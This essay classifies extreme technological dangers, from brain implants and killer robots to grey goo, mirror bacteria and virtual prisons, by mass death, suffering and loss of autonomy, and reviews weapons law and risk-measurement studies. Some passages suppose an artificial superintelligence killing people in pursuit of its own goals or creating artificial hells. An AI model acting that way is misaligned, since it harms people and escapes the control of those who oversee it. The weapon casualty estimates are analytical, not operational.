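Doctors already change brain activity with implants. In deep brain stimulation, electrodes send pulses into the brain to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a version made by Medtronic that records signals from the patient's brain and adjusts the pulses automatically. One implant therefore both reads the brain and alters it, two functions that Dvorsky lists separately.

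The treatment makes some patients impulsive or apathetic, and their relatives sometimes notice before they do. Dvorsky feared that criminals and "paranoid governments" would deliberately change people's minds without their knowledge, but here the change is an accidental side effect. His evidence was an experiment in which participants communicated from brain to brain over the internet, a much simpler feat than rewriting memories.

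Dvorsky expected the danger to grow once people were using connected implants. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a 68-year-old woman in Michigan, the first participant in a trial of an implant by the company Paradromics. The implant records from more than 400 electrodes and transmits the signals wirelessly from her chest. An intruder could attack the wireless link, but because this implant records brain activity, a successful intruder might learn what she was trying to say without being able to alter her thoughts.

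Someone who controlled a device that stimulates the brain could cause fear or pain as well as influence choices. Brain hacking therefore belongs under disvalue as well as autonomy, and the two harms need different protections. A limit on the strength of the pulses might prevent agony but still let an attacker make the user slightly more trusting each week.

### Autonomous weapons

LaTorra told Dvorsky that killer robots would not need anything like human intelligence, and the weapons now in use support his claim. For decades, armies have had munitions that circle over an area and dive at radar transmitters they detect. By 2025, drones in the war in Ukraine could finish an attack by themselves after jamming cut the link to the operator, who had usually already picked the target. In 2021, United Nations experts reported that autonomous weapons were among those used against retreating fighters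 in Libya, but did not establish that any had killed someone without a human decision.

These weapons are still far from threatening human extinction. LaTorra's scenario requires an arms race that produces machines no human-controlled force can defeat, followed by an accident or a successful hack. A loss of autonomy requires much less. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd might refuse, but robots would not. A small group could then hold power against the wishes of almost everyone else, even if the robots killed few people and always obeyed their owners.

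Better aim would prevent some of the deaths but would not solve that problem. It might even make the robots more useful to a dictator, who could kill opponents without enraging their neighbours.

### Self-replicating nanotechnology

Nobody has built the machines in Dvorsky's first entry, so the evidence consists of calculations. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, worked out how fast self-replicating machines could turn the living world into copies of themselves, a process he called ecophagy. If nothing slowed their growth, the time would be:

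*t* = τ × ln(*M* / *M*₀)

Here *M*₀ is the mass of the first machine, *M* is the mass of all the machines at the end, and τ is the time in which their total mass grows about 2.7 times. With Freitas's figures for the two masses, the logarithm is about 76. If τ were 100 seconds, the machines would finish in 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

Waste heat makes that speed implausible. Freitas assumed that making each kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules, so a population growing this quickly would burn the plants and animals it was consuming. The final doubling alone would have to take about 12 days to keep the Earth's surface from getting hotter than boiling water. If the machines worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, the whole process would take about 20 months.

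The 20 months that Dvorsky calls the worst case describe a slow attack. Freitas chose 4°C because it was close to what climate scientists could detect immediately. Faster machines would finish sooner, but their heat would reveal them. Freitas thought a slow attack would have the best chance of escaping early notice, which makes it worse in that respect. His confidence that people could stop it depends on someone watching for the signs and having a defence ready.

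He also thought such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing one that could digest every kind of living thing would take long and deliberate work. K. Eric Drexler had made the danger famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, where he warned that replicators could reduce the biosphere to dust in days. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that the fear had hampered public debate and distracted people from more serious issues. He and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody needed to build self-replicating machines, because manufacturing with molecular precision would be simpler and more efficient without them. They did not claim that runaway replicators were physically impossible.

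That answers the worry about a factory accident better than the worry about a weapon, since an attacker might want the replication itself. Freitas and Ralph Merkle addressed deliberate misuse in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, arguing that attempts to block research would fail and would mostly slow the responsible groups working on defences. The computer scientist Bill Joy was sceptical of such defences, because a protective swarm might itself malfunction and attack living things.

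Sandberg adds two other weapons to Dvorsky's entry on nanotechnology: "smart poisons" that creep up on their victims, and devices that stop machines or organisms from working. Both could kill, so neither is a reason to move it out of the group for mass death.

### Pathogens and mirror bacteria

Unlike the replicators, weaponised pathogens already exist. Their potential death toll is less certain than Dvorsky suggests. He repeats an estimate that engineered bird flu could kill half of humanity. About half of the people with confirmed cases of H5N1 bird flu have died, but that share would apply to the whole world only if everybody caught the virus and doctors had not missed many mild cases.

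A newer warning concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made and which could be dangerous even if nobody intended them as a weapon. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same form for its proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not attack them. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants over much of the world. The scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

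Dvorsky's heading, "weaponised pathogens", would exclude mirror bacteria, because the researchers who might make them would be studying biology or developing drugs, not building weapons. Sandberg's group includes them, since it is defined by the deaths a technology could cause, whatever its makers intended. Mirror bacteria also resemble Freitas's replicators more than an ordinary virus does, because they would reproduce in the environment and natural enemies might not stop them.

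### Machines that might have experiences

Researchers can test whether a drone can find a target, but they have no accepted test for whether a machine is conscious. A chatbot's statement that it is in pain is weak evidence, because the chatbot was trained on text written by people who feel pain.

Two leading theories of consciousness disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as memory, planning and speech. A computer program could be organised in the same way. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran.

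In a joint test published in *Nature* in 2025, researchers working with supporters of both theories recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. The results contradicted some of the predictions of each theory, so scientists cannot use either one with confidence to decide whether a machine is suffering. They don't yet agree whether there would be a victim at all in the case of a conscious machine, which is a more basic disagreement than any they may have about how many people a pathogen would kill.

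If conscious machines existed, suffering might not be the only harm. Helm told Dvorsky that trapping a conscious being in a machine and making it work would amount to slavery. The charge would remain even if engineers prevented suffering by designing a machine that enjoyed every task and could not want anything else, and some people would think this design made it worse. "Threat to autonomy" normally refers to people, so the label fits only if we count such a machine as a person.

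### Virtual prisons and artificial hells

Virtual prisons also depend on conscious software. Roache wrote *Enhanced punishment* in response to the murder of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whose mother and stepfather had starved and beaten him. They received life sentences with a minimum of 30 years, and Roache asked whether technology could make such a sentence more severe.

Her best-known example is a 1,000-year sentence for a mind uploaded to a computer and running a million times faster than normal. A thousand years is about 8.77 million hours, so the sentence would take 8 hours and 46 minutes, which Roache gives as eight and a half hours. She adds that the prisoner could then have several hundred years of rehabilitation before the evening, and that this would cost taxpayers much less than keeping someone alive in a cell for 1,000 years.

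The arithmetic is simple, but the example makes four assumptions about uploaded minds:

1. A scan can capture everything about a brain that matters to the mind.
2. The resulting program has experiences.
3. The program is the same person as the criminal.
4. Running it faster does not change what the prisoner feels, so all 1,000 years seem to pass.

Nobody has come close to testing these on a human being. In 2024 researchers published a map of the connections among the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a map of their connections would not by itself be a working mind.

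The kind of harm depends on which assumptions hold. If the program has no experiences, nobody serves the sentence. If it has experiences but is only a copy, the state punishes a new being who remembers the crime but didn't commit it, while the criminal may go free. If the scan destroys the brain without transferring the person, the sentence is an execution. Roache doubts that philosophers will ever settle these questions well enough for anyone to use uploading as a punishment.

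Even a successful upload might not suffer for the whole sentence. One reader of Roache's post observed that most prisoners prefer life in prison to death, so extra centuries could be a benefit. In a later reply to her critics, quoted by Afflictor, Roache similarly said it is unclear whether hundreds of years in prison would be a more severe punishment than a present-day life sentence. Another reader noted that states wanting to increase suffering already have whips and racks, and that Britain rejects them on moral grounds. Uploading would mainly add duration and low cost.

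Roache also suggests methods that could increase suffering without uploaded minds. Research on how people perceive time might allow prisons to make a sentence feel longer. Robot guards could make it harsher, because prisons now have to keep inmates fairly content to protect human staff. Robots used this way would create disvalue, although they would not be designed to kill.

Hell engineering needs fewer assumptions about identity. The builder of an artificial hell might not care whether its inhabitants were the original people, copies or new minds, as long as they suffered. If conscious software is impossible, a hell would need living victims, perhaps with devices attached to their brains. The number of victims and their lifespan would then limit its size.

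### The nine technologies against the three harms

In the table, the main harm is the one that Sandberg assigned. The secondary harms follow from the reasons above.

| Technology | Mass death or extinction | Disvalue | Threat to autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponised nanotechnology | **Main:** replicators could consume the living world | – | – |
| Conscious machines | – | **Main:** the machines could suffer | Secondary: owners could force them to work |
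| Artificial superintelligence | **Main:** it could kill people in pursuit of its own goals | Secondary: it could create artificial hells | Secondary: people would be at its mercy |
| Mind-reading devices | – | Secondary: constant fear could make life intolerable | **Main:** a state could punish thoughts |
| Brain-hacking devices | – | Secondary: a controller could cause pain or fear | **Main:** a controller could change people's choices |
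| Autonomous killer robots | **Main:** an arms race could end in slaughter | – | Secondary: a few people, or the robots, could rule everyone else |
| Weaponised pathogens | **Main:** a disease could spread around the world | – | – |
| Virtual prisons | – | **Main:** sentences could last for centuries | Secondary: jailers would control everything the prisoner perceives |
| Hell engineering | – | **Main:** victims could suffer almost without limit | Secondary: victims could not leave |

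Only two of the nine technologies, nanotechnology and pathogens, fall under just one kind of danger. Six fall under two, and superintelligence falls under all three. An epidemic can disable survivors for years, and anyone who counts that as extreme suffering would put pathogens under a second kind.

Sandberg's group for mass death holds up best, because none of the five technologies outside it also threatens mass death. All eight secondary harms are disvalue or threats to autonomy. Threats to autonomy extend furthest beyond their group, since Sandberg puts only two technologies there but seven threaten autonomy in some way. This makes it more serious that his criteria for objectively evil technology leave autonomy out, because judging killer robots only by deaths and suffering would miss the danger of a bloodless dictatorship.

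The three kinds of danger therefore work better as labels that can be combined than as separate groups. A second label is useful when removing the first danger would leave the second in place. For example, a virtual prison could be comfortable and still hold someone for 1,000 years, and a contented machine could still be a slave. Someone who had classified each technology only by its main harm might think that removing that harm solved the problem.

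Labels also have drawbacks. People may disagree more often about whether a secondary harm is direct enough to count than about which harm is the main one. If they count every remote possibility, all nine technologies get all three labels, and the labels no longer distinguish between them. Two technologies can also share a label even though one is far worse, as with the fear of having one's thoughts read and the anguish of an artificial hell.

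A label on a device also cannot show who controls it. Harrell's implant gives him more autonomy, but the same electrodes and software would take that autonomy away if the police could switch them on to question him, so the label would have to describe how the device is used.

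## How law groups weapons and technologies by the harm they do

There are laws against each of Sandberg's three kinds of harm, but no treaty or statute uses them to group technologies. Governments first agreed to limit the suffering caused by weapons in 1868, in response to a new kind of bullet. They defined weapons of mass destruction in 1948, three years after Hiroshima. Most rules that protect people's minds from machines are less than ten years old. Different people wrote these laws to solve different problems, and there are large gaps between the laws.

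### Weapons of mass destruction

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for the elimination of atomic bombs and other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) traces the official use of the phrase to this statement. The United Nations later needed a definition because its Commission for Conventional Armaments had to know which weapons were outside its mandate.

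According to TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date*, the American adviser Franklin Lindsay suggested counting anything that could kill and destroy as widely as an epidemic or a natural disaster as a weapon of mass destruction. The commission adopted a list instead. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) quotes the 1948 text, which names "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons". The 1948 text also includes any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other listed weapons.

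Lindsay would have sorted weapons purely by the scale of the harm. The adopted definition covers any weapon of a named type, however few people it can kill, but covers a new type only if it is destructive enough. The threshold is unclear, because a new weapon might be as destructive as a chemical shell but far less destructive than an atomic bomb.

The category "weapons of mass destruction" let diplomats ban a whole class of weapons from a place without agreeing on every item in the class. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans them from orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans them from the ocean floor. Kallenborn's *In Defense of 'WMD'* points out that neither treaty defines the term narrowly, so both could cover weapons nobody had thought of when they were written. It also notes that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined the main treaties on nuclear, chemical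 and biological weapons, whereas China, Russia and the United States have not joined the landmine treaty. But each of those three main treaties covers one kind of weapon, so their success doesn't depend on the shared label.

The physicist Panofsky (1998), in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, objected that the three kinds of weapon differ in how many people they kill, how well people can defend themselves and what an army could use them for. The differences in lethality are enormous. In the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, written for the US Congress in 1993, analysts estimated the deaths from attacks on a city with 3,000 to 10,000 unprotected people per square kilometre. Enemark repeats most of their figures:

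| Attack | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Missile with 300 kg of sarin, a nerve agent | 60–200 |
| Missile with 30 kg of anthrax spores | 30,000–100,000 |
| Atomic bomb the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima | 23,000–80,000 |
| One-megaton hydrogen bomb | 570,000–1.9 million |
| Aircraft spraying 1,000 kg of sarin | 300–8,000 |
| Aircraft spraying 100 kg of anthrax spores | 130,000–3 million |

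The figures for aircraft vary so much mainly because of the weather. The spores would drift over a much larger area on a calm, clear night than on a sunny day. But in all the weather conditions the analysts considered, the anthrax would kill hundreds of times as many people as the sarin, with a tenth of the weight.

Enemark complains that officials and academics cite these estimates without mentioning that the analysts themselves called their assumptions "somewhat arbitrary". Past attacks have been much less deadly. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and a cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13. Only 2 to 3% of the soldiers gassed on the Western Front in the First World War died. The worst chemical attack Enemark lists, on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, killed up to 5,000 people, but the Iraqi forces also used conventional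 weapons. For biological weapons, however, past attacks can't show whether the estimates are right, because nobody is known to have sprayed anthrax efficiently over a large city.

Conventional weapons have sometimes killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb did. Enemark cites an estimate of 100,000 deaths from one night of firebombing in Tokyo in March 1945. The Office of Technology Assessment excluded such raids because its criterion for weapons of mass destruction was "killing more with less", meaning that one such weapon does the damage of hundreds or thousands of ordinary ones. A sarin missile that kills 60 people hardly meets that criterion.

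Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons differ as much in the defences available against them as in their death tolls. Gas masks and protective clothing work against chemical and biological weapons, and vaccines can work against germs if doctors know the strain in advance. Panofsky saw no comparable protection from nuclear weapons. In the Second World War, British air defences shot down about one in ten attacking aircraft, which was enough to wear down the German squadrons after several raids. If the aircraft had carried large hydrogen bombs, a single bomber getting through would have destroyed most of London.

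The law does not follow this order of danger. Panofsky found it contradictory that treaties ban everyone from possessing chemical and biological weapons while five countries may legally keep nuclear weapons, which are by far the most destructive. A treaty banning nuclear weapons has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

The shared label may also have made the 2003 invasion of Iraq easier to justify. Before the invasion, American officials accused Iraq of hiding chemical and biological weapons, and critics say that calling these "weapons of mass destruction" made them sound as dangerous as nuclear bombs. Cirincione (2005), in *The End of “WMD”*, announced that the reference book *Deadly Arsenals* would stop using the term for a similar reason.

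The term also fails the test of reliability. Enemark cites a survey by Seth Carus that found more than 40 definitions. American criminal law uses a very broad one, under which prosecutors have brought charges over pipe bombs and a bomb hidden in a shoe.

Kallenborn accepts that "weapon of mass destruction" is a vague term but thinks the alternatives are worse. The usual alternative, "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" (CBRN), is precise, but it groups someone who throws acid with a government that stockpiles nerve agents, and it gives no guidance on new weapons. His main example of a new weapon is a swarm of armed drones that choose their own targets. A thousand of them, each carrying as much explosive as a hand grenade, might kill a great many people, and they could not reliably tell a farmer holding a rake from a soldier with a rifle. He admits that the figure of 1,000 is only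 a rough starting point. If such a swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction, the Outer Space Treaty already prohibits placing it in orbit.

Kallenborn's answer to the charge that the label confuses people is less convincing. In a 2012 poll, 17% of Americans supported military intervention in Syria, but 63% would have supported it if the Syrian government had used chemical weapons on civilians. He concludes that people take chemical weapons seriously in their own right. But chemical weapons had shared a label with nuclear ones for decades, so the poll can't show how people would have reacted without that label.

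Grouping CBRN hazards is useful to rescue workers, even if it misleads a government deciding whether to go to war. *Technological and biological hazards*, a guide from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), puts them together because many of the preparations are the same. People near a chemical leak or a damaged reactor, for example, should avoid the contaminated area, shelter indoors if they can't leave, and wash off anything that has settled on them.

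### Banning purposes instead of substances

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons base their prohibitions on a substance's intended purpose, because a ban on all dangerous substances would also ban useful ones. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, and doctors treat muscle spasms with botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known.

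The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to make or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A vaccine laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax, but a warehouse full of dried spores would be very hard to justify. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as farming, medicine or industry, and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Police can therefore legally use tear gas against rioters, even though the convention bans armies from using it in battle.

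The chemical convention does include lists of substances, but they mainly determine what factories must declare and where inspectors look. An unlisted substance can still be a chemical weapon. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent. The lists did not include these agents until later, but using one as a weapon was already illegal.

Toxins such as ricin fall under both conventions because living things produce them but they are not alive. The overlap causes no problem here because both prohibit hostile use, so nobody has to decide which one applies before condemning an attack.

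This method is hard to enforce because inspectors can't tell what a substance is for just by seeing it. The biological convention has no system of inspections, and an attempt to negotiate one collapsed in 2001. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from one of its military facilities in 1979 and killed around 70 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Checking has become harder since 1993, when the Office of Technology Assessment could still write that such germs and toxins had relatively few legitimate uses because the biotechnology industry was in its infancy.

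A ban on hostile purposes also does little to prevent dangerous work by people who mean well. Under the biological convention, researchers could create mirror bacteria to develop drugs, as long as they could justify the type and quantity. Someone applying Sandberg's criteria could still condemn that research.

### Unnecessary suffering

In the 1860s the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on contact with soft material, including a human body. The Russian government did not want to use it or to let other countries use it, so it called a conference in St Petersburg. The resulting Declaration of 1868 banned explosive and inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams.

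The Declaration's reasoning mattered more than its specific ban on explosive bullets. According to the Declaration, the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's armed forces, and disabling as many soldiers as possible is enough to achieve it. A weapon exceeds that aim if it needlessly increases the suffering of disabled men or makes their death inevitable. An ordinary bullet already disables a soldier, so an explosive one only makes the wound worse. The weight limit exempted artillery shells because a bursting shell can disable several soldiers or destroy equipment.

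Later treaties turned this reasoning into a general rule. The 1977 version prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The International Court of Justice explained in 1996 that suffering is unnecessary if it exceeds the harm that is unavoidable in achieving a legitimate military aim. The rule therefore permits even severe suffering if such an aim requires it.

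The limit is difficult to define. In the 1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed medical criteria, including whether a weapon killed more than about a quarter of its victims before they reached hospital. Governments objected that doctors can measure an injury but can't judge whether it was militarily necessary, and the ICRC withdrew the criteria in 2001.

Bans on particular weapons have worked better. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). It consists of a general agreement and separate protocols. One protocol prohibits weapons that injure people with fragments that X-rays can't detect, such as pieces of plastic, because surgeons would struggle to find them. Another, from 1995,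 prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies had hardly used such lasers, so this is a rare case of governments banning a weapon before it spread. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide missiles, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident.

All of these rules protect human beings. The St Petersburg Declaration refers to the sufferings of "disabled men", and treaties on war treat machines as objects that armies may destroy if there is a military reason. If a conscious drone felt pain when it was hit, the rules would not require armies to consider that pain. The rules apply only in war. Many police forces use bullets that expand in the body, which treaties forbid soldiers to use against one another.

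The UN Convention against Torture of 1984 comes closest to covering virtual prisons and artificial hells, and it applies in peacetime as well as in war. It covers severe pain that officials deliberately inflict on a person. It excludes pain that results only from lawful punishment, so a government might argue that a 1,000-year virtual sentence was legal. If the prisoner were an uploaded mind, a court would first have to decide whether it was a person.

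Laws can protect beings that are not human. In 2022 Britain passed an act under which a committee examines how government policies affect the welfare of animals that can feel. The act includes octopuses, crabs and lobsters, which were added after a review of the scientific evidence. Parliament could add machines in the same way, but the reviewers would need evidence that machines can feel.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

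Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the convention that bans blinding lasers. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* describes how opposition from Russia, the United States and others kept the convention's 2021 review conference from agreeing to start drafting rules.

The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that imposes no new restrictions. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts have two years to develop an international instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

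Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority, and in October one of its committees had approved a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 countries in favour.

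Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly talk about civilians and human control. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that directly target people. An unpredictable weapon might kill the wrong person. The objection to targeting people would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Many supporters think that a person should make every decision to kill and answer for it.

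In 2018 the United States submitted a paper to the talks arguing that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and so reduce civilian deaths. At the 2021 conference it said it preferred a non-binding text that would clarify existing law and encourage responsible behaviour. Stern reports that Russia did not want to restrict itself in advance. Both sides therefore agree that civilian deaths matter but disagree about whether autonomy would cause or prevent them.

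The dispute has little to do with unnecessary suffering, this convention's older concern. A soldier wounded by a drone that chose its own target suffers no more than one wounded by the same explosive from a drone with a human pilot. The convention also doesn't apply to riots and other disturbances short of armed conflict, so it could not prevent the bloodless dictatorship that autonomous robots might make possible. A treaty negotiated under it would probably not stop a government from using robots against protesters.

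### Manipulation and mind reading

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains some of the first legal bans based on what a machine does to someone's mind, in force since 2 February 2025. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the system leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

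A chatbot that tricked a pensioner into giving away her savings would meet these conditions, but one that tricked her into switching brands of tea probably would not. Under this ban, as under Sandberg's second criterion, lost autonomy is a reason to act only when there is further harm.

The ban on emotion recognition requires no proof of harm. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble justifies the ban on the grounds that such systems rest on weak science, since people express feelings differently, and that employees and pupils are in a poor position to refuse. The Act also bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's political opinions or trade union membership. This ban would probably apply to an employer who scanned job applicants' brains for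 union sympathies, if a court accepted brain recordings as biometric data.

Dvorsky was worried about the police, whom the Act restricts less. Police may use emotion recognition under the conditions for "high-risk" systems, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights might help because it protects freedom of thought, even in a national emergency, but courts have had almost no opportunity to apply that protection to machines.

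UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, has dealt with brain devices more directly. Its members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology at a conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan. The UK National Commission for UNESCO dates the adoption to 11 November 2025, and Smedley (2025) says the Recommendation came into force the next day. Some accounts date the adoption itself to 12 November.

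According to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, the Recommendation urges governments to protect mental privacy, prevent misuse by companies and employers, and supervise products that can influence behaviour or make people dependent on them. It therefore covers both mind reading and brain hacking. It also calls for protecting other information that could reveal someone's mental state.

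The Recommendation is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, so "in force" is a misleading way to describe it. A person whose employer ignored it could not sue under it. Binding rules depend on national or local law. Chile changed its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado added neural data to its privacy law in 2024.

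### The four test technologies under these laws

| Technology | Mass destruction | Unnecessary suffering | Manipulation and mental privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponised pathogens | Covered by name, if lethal | Covered in war | Not covered |
| Artificial superintelligence | Covered only if it is a weapon of comparable effect | Covers weapons it might use in war, but not the system itself | Covered in the EU if it manipulates people and causes significant harm |
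| Mind-reading devices | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered, with few limits on the police |
| Conscious machines | Not covered | The machine's own suffering is not covered | The machine's own autonomy is not covered |

Pathogens are the easiest to classify, although the 1948 definition includes only "lethal" biological weapons. A germ that made a whole city ill for two weeks without killing anyone would not count. The Biological Weapons Convention bans that germ anyway, because its rule depends on purpose rather than the number of deaths.

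Superintelligence fits poorly into most of these laws because they begin with a weapon or a hostile purpose. Suppose a company built a superintelligence to discover drugs and it killed a billion people while pursuing some goal of its own. The death toll would far exceed that of any atomic bomb, but the clause on future weapons would apply only if someone had built or used the system as a weapon. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and those duties do not depend on a hostile purpose.

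None of the three sets of rules protects conscious machines. An owner could make one suffer for years without breaking any of them. Harming a conscious machine might be illegal only if it damaged someone else's property.

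## Hazards grouped by measurement: the 93-hazard study and the psychology of risk

Diplomats relied on judgment when they put nerve gas and atomic bombs in one category in 1948. In the 1970s and early 1980s, two groups of American researchers tried to base categories on measurement instead. They scored many hazards on the same list of traits and used statistics to find which traits tend to occur together.

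One group, at Clark University in Massachusetts, scored hazards mainly from technical data, such as how far a chemical spreads and how many people it kills. The other, at Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, asked members of the public and experts for their opinions. The psychologist Paul Slovic worked with both groups.

### How factor analysis works

Both groups used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many traits to a few. Suppose someone scores four hazards from 1 to 9 on four traits (the numbers are invented):

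| Hazard | Deaths in the worst accident | Distance the harm reaches | Delay before people fall ill | Time the danger lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 8 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Asbestos roof | 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Nuclear reactor | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Scores in the first two columns rise and fall together, and so do scores in the last two. But a high score in the first pair doesn't help predict the scores in the second. The dam and the reactor could both kill many people over a wide area, but only the reactor could make people ill decades later.

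We can therefore replace each pair of scores with its average. The dam gets 8.5 and 1.5, and the asbestos roof gets 1.5 and 8.5. Every original score is within half a point of its average. The averages account for 98% of the variation in the table, measured by squaring each score's distance from its column's mean and adding the squares. The two averages are simple "factors", and the 98% is the "variance explained". Real data are messier, so factor analysis gives each trait its own weight in each factor.

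Researchers have to name the factors themselves. One might call the first factor "scale" and another might call it "violence", and readers would draw different conclusions from each name. The factors can also reflect only traits that someone scored. The table has no column for pain, so no factor could represent it.

### The 93 hazards

The Clark group wanted to help governments decide which hazards to deal with first. In *Methods for Analyzing and Comparing Technological Hazards*, Hohenemser, Goble and colleagues (1986) cite an estimate that the unwanted side effects of technology play a part in 17 to 31% of deaths in the United States. They put the total cost of these side effects, including prevention, at 7 to 12% of the gross national product.

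Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983), in *The nature of technological hazard*, scored 93 hazards. Their unit of classification was a technology together with one way in which it does harm, so cars appear once for crashes and again for pollution. The 12 traits, which they called descriptors, follow a hazard from the purpose of the technology to the deaths it causes:

| Descriptor | What it measures | Factor |
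|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Whether people designed the technology to harm living things | Biocidal |
| Spatial extent | How far the harm from one event reaches | None |
| Concentration | How far the released energy or material exceeds natural levels | Global |
| Persistence | How long the release stays dangerous | Delay |
| Recurrence | The average time between releases | Catastrophic |
| Population at risk | How many people could be exposed | Global |
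| Delay | The time between exposure and harm | Delay |
| Annual human mortality | Deaths in an average year | Mortality |
| Maximum human mortality | Deaths in the worst credible event | Catastrophic |
| Transgenerational effects | Whether later generations are at risk | Delay |
| Potential nonhuman mortality | The worst possible loss of animals and plants | Biocidal |
| Experienced nonhuman mortality | The loss of animals and plants so far | Biocidal |

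Eight of the descriptors have logarithmic scales, on which each step up means roughly ten times as much. A hazard that kills 5,000 people a year therefore scores one step higher than a hazard that kills 500. The other four have three levels. For intentionality, a technology scores 3 if it is not meant to harm living things, 6 if it is meant to harm living things other than people, and 9 if it is meant to harm people.

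The five factors account for about four-fifths of the variation in the scores. Annual human mortality forms a factor by itself, so a hazard's annual death toll is a poor guide to its other traits, such as whether it could cause a sudden disaster or harm people not yet born.

Hazards that release energy, such as crashes and explosions, are usually over within a minute and hurt their victims immediately. Released materials typically stay dangerous for much longer and take longer to cause illness. A seat belt therefore has to work at the moment of the crash, but a cleanup can still prevent illness months after a chemical spill.

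### Seven classes and five marks of extreme hazard

The researchers used the factors to make seven classes. A hazard with an extreme score on one factor goes into the class for that factor. A hazard that is extreme on two or more goes into a class of "multiple extreme hazards", and one that is extreme on none is simply a "hazard". Robert Kates, the geographer in the group, later summarised the five kinds of extreme hazard in *Managing Technological Hazards* and gave an example of each:

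| Class | Examples from the 1983 study | Kates's later example |
|---|---|---|
| Made to kill living things | Chainsaws, antibiotics, vaccines | Chemical pesticides |
| Long-lasting and delayed | Uranium mining, rubber manufacture | Asbestos |
| Rare catastrophe | Explosions of liquefied natural gas, airliner crashes | Jumbo jets |
| Common killer | Car crashes, black lung disease from coal mining | Motor vehicles |
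| Global and diffuse | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, damage to the ozone layer from supersonic aircraft | Acid rain |
| Extreme on several factors | Nuclear war, pesticides, recombinant DNA | – |
| Extreme on none | Aspirin, bicycles, skateboards | – |

Antibiotics and vaccines are in the first class because their purpose is to destroy or disable germs. A technology can therefore be classed as "extreme" without being bad. None of the 12 descriptors measures a technology's benefits, so the classes can't show which technologies people should give up. Both of Sandberg's criteria, however, compare the harm with the benefits.

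Kates also pointed out that a very hazardous technology need not be surprising; everyone knows that cars kill people, for example. He thought scientists would struggle to measure the effects of small doses of toxic chemicals and radiation without a major advance in understanding how such exposures cause harm. Although the scale looks exact, the annual death scores for those hazards must be partly guesswork.

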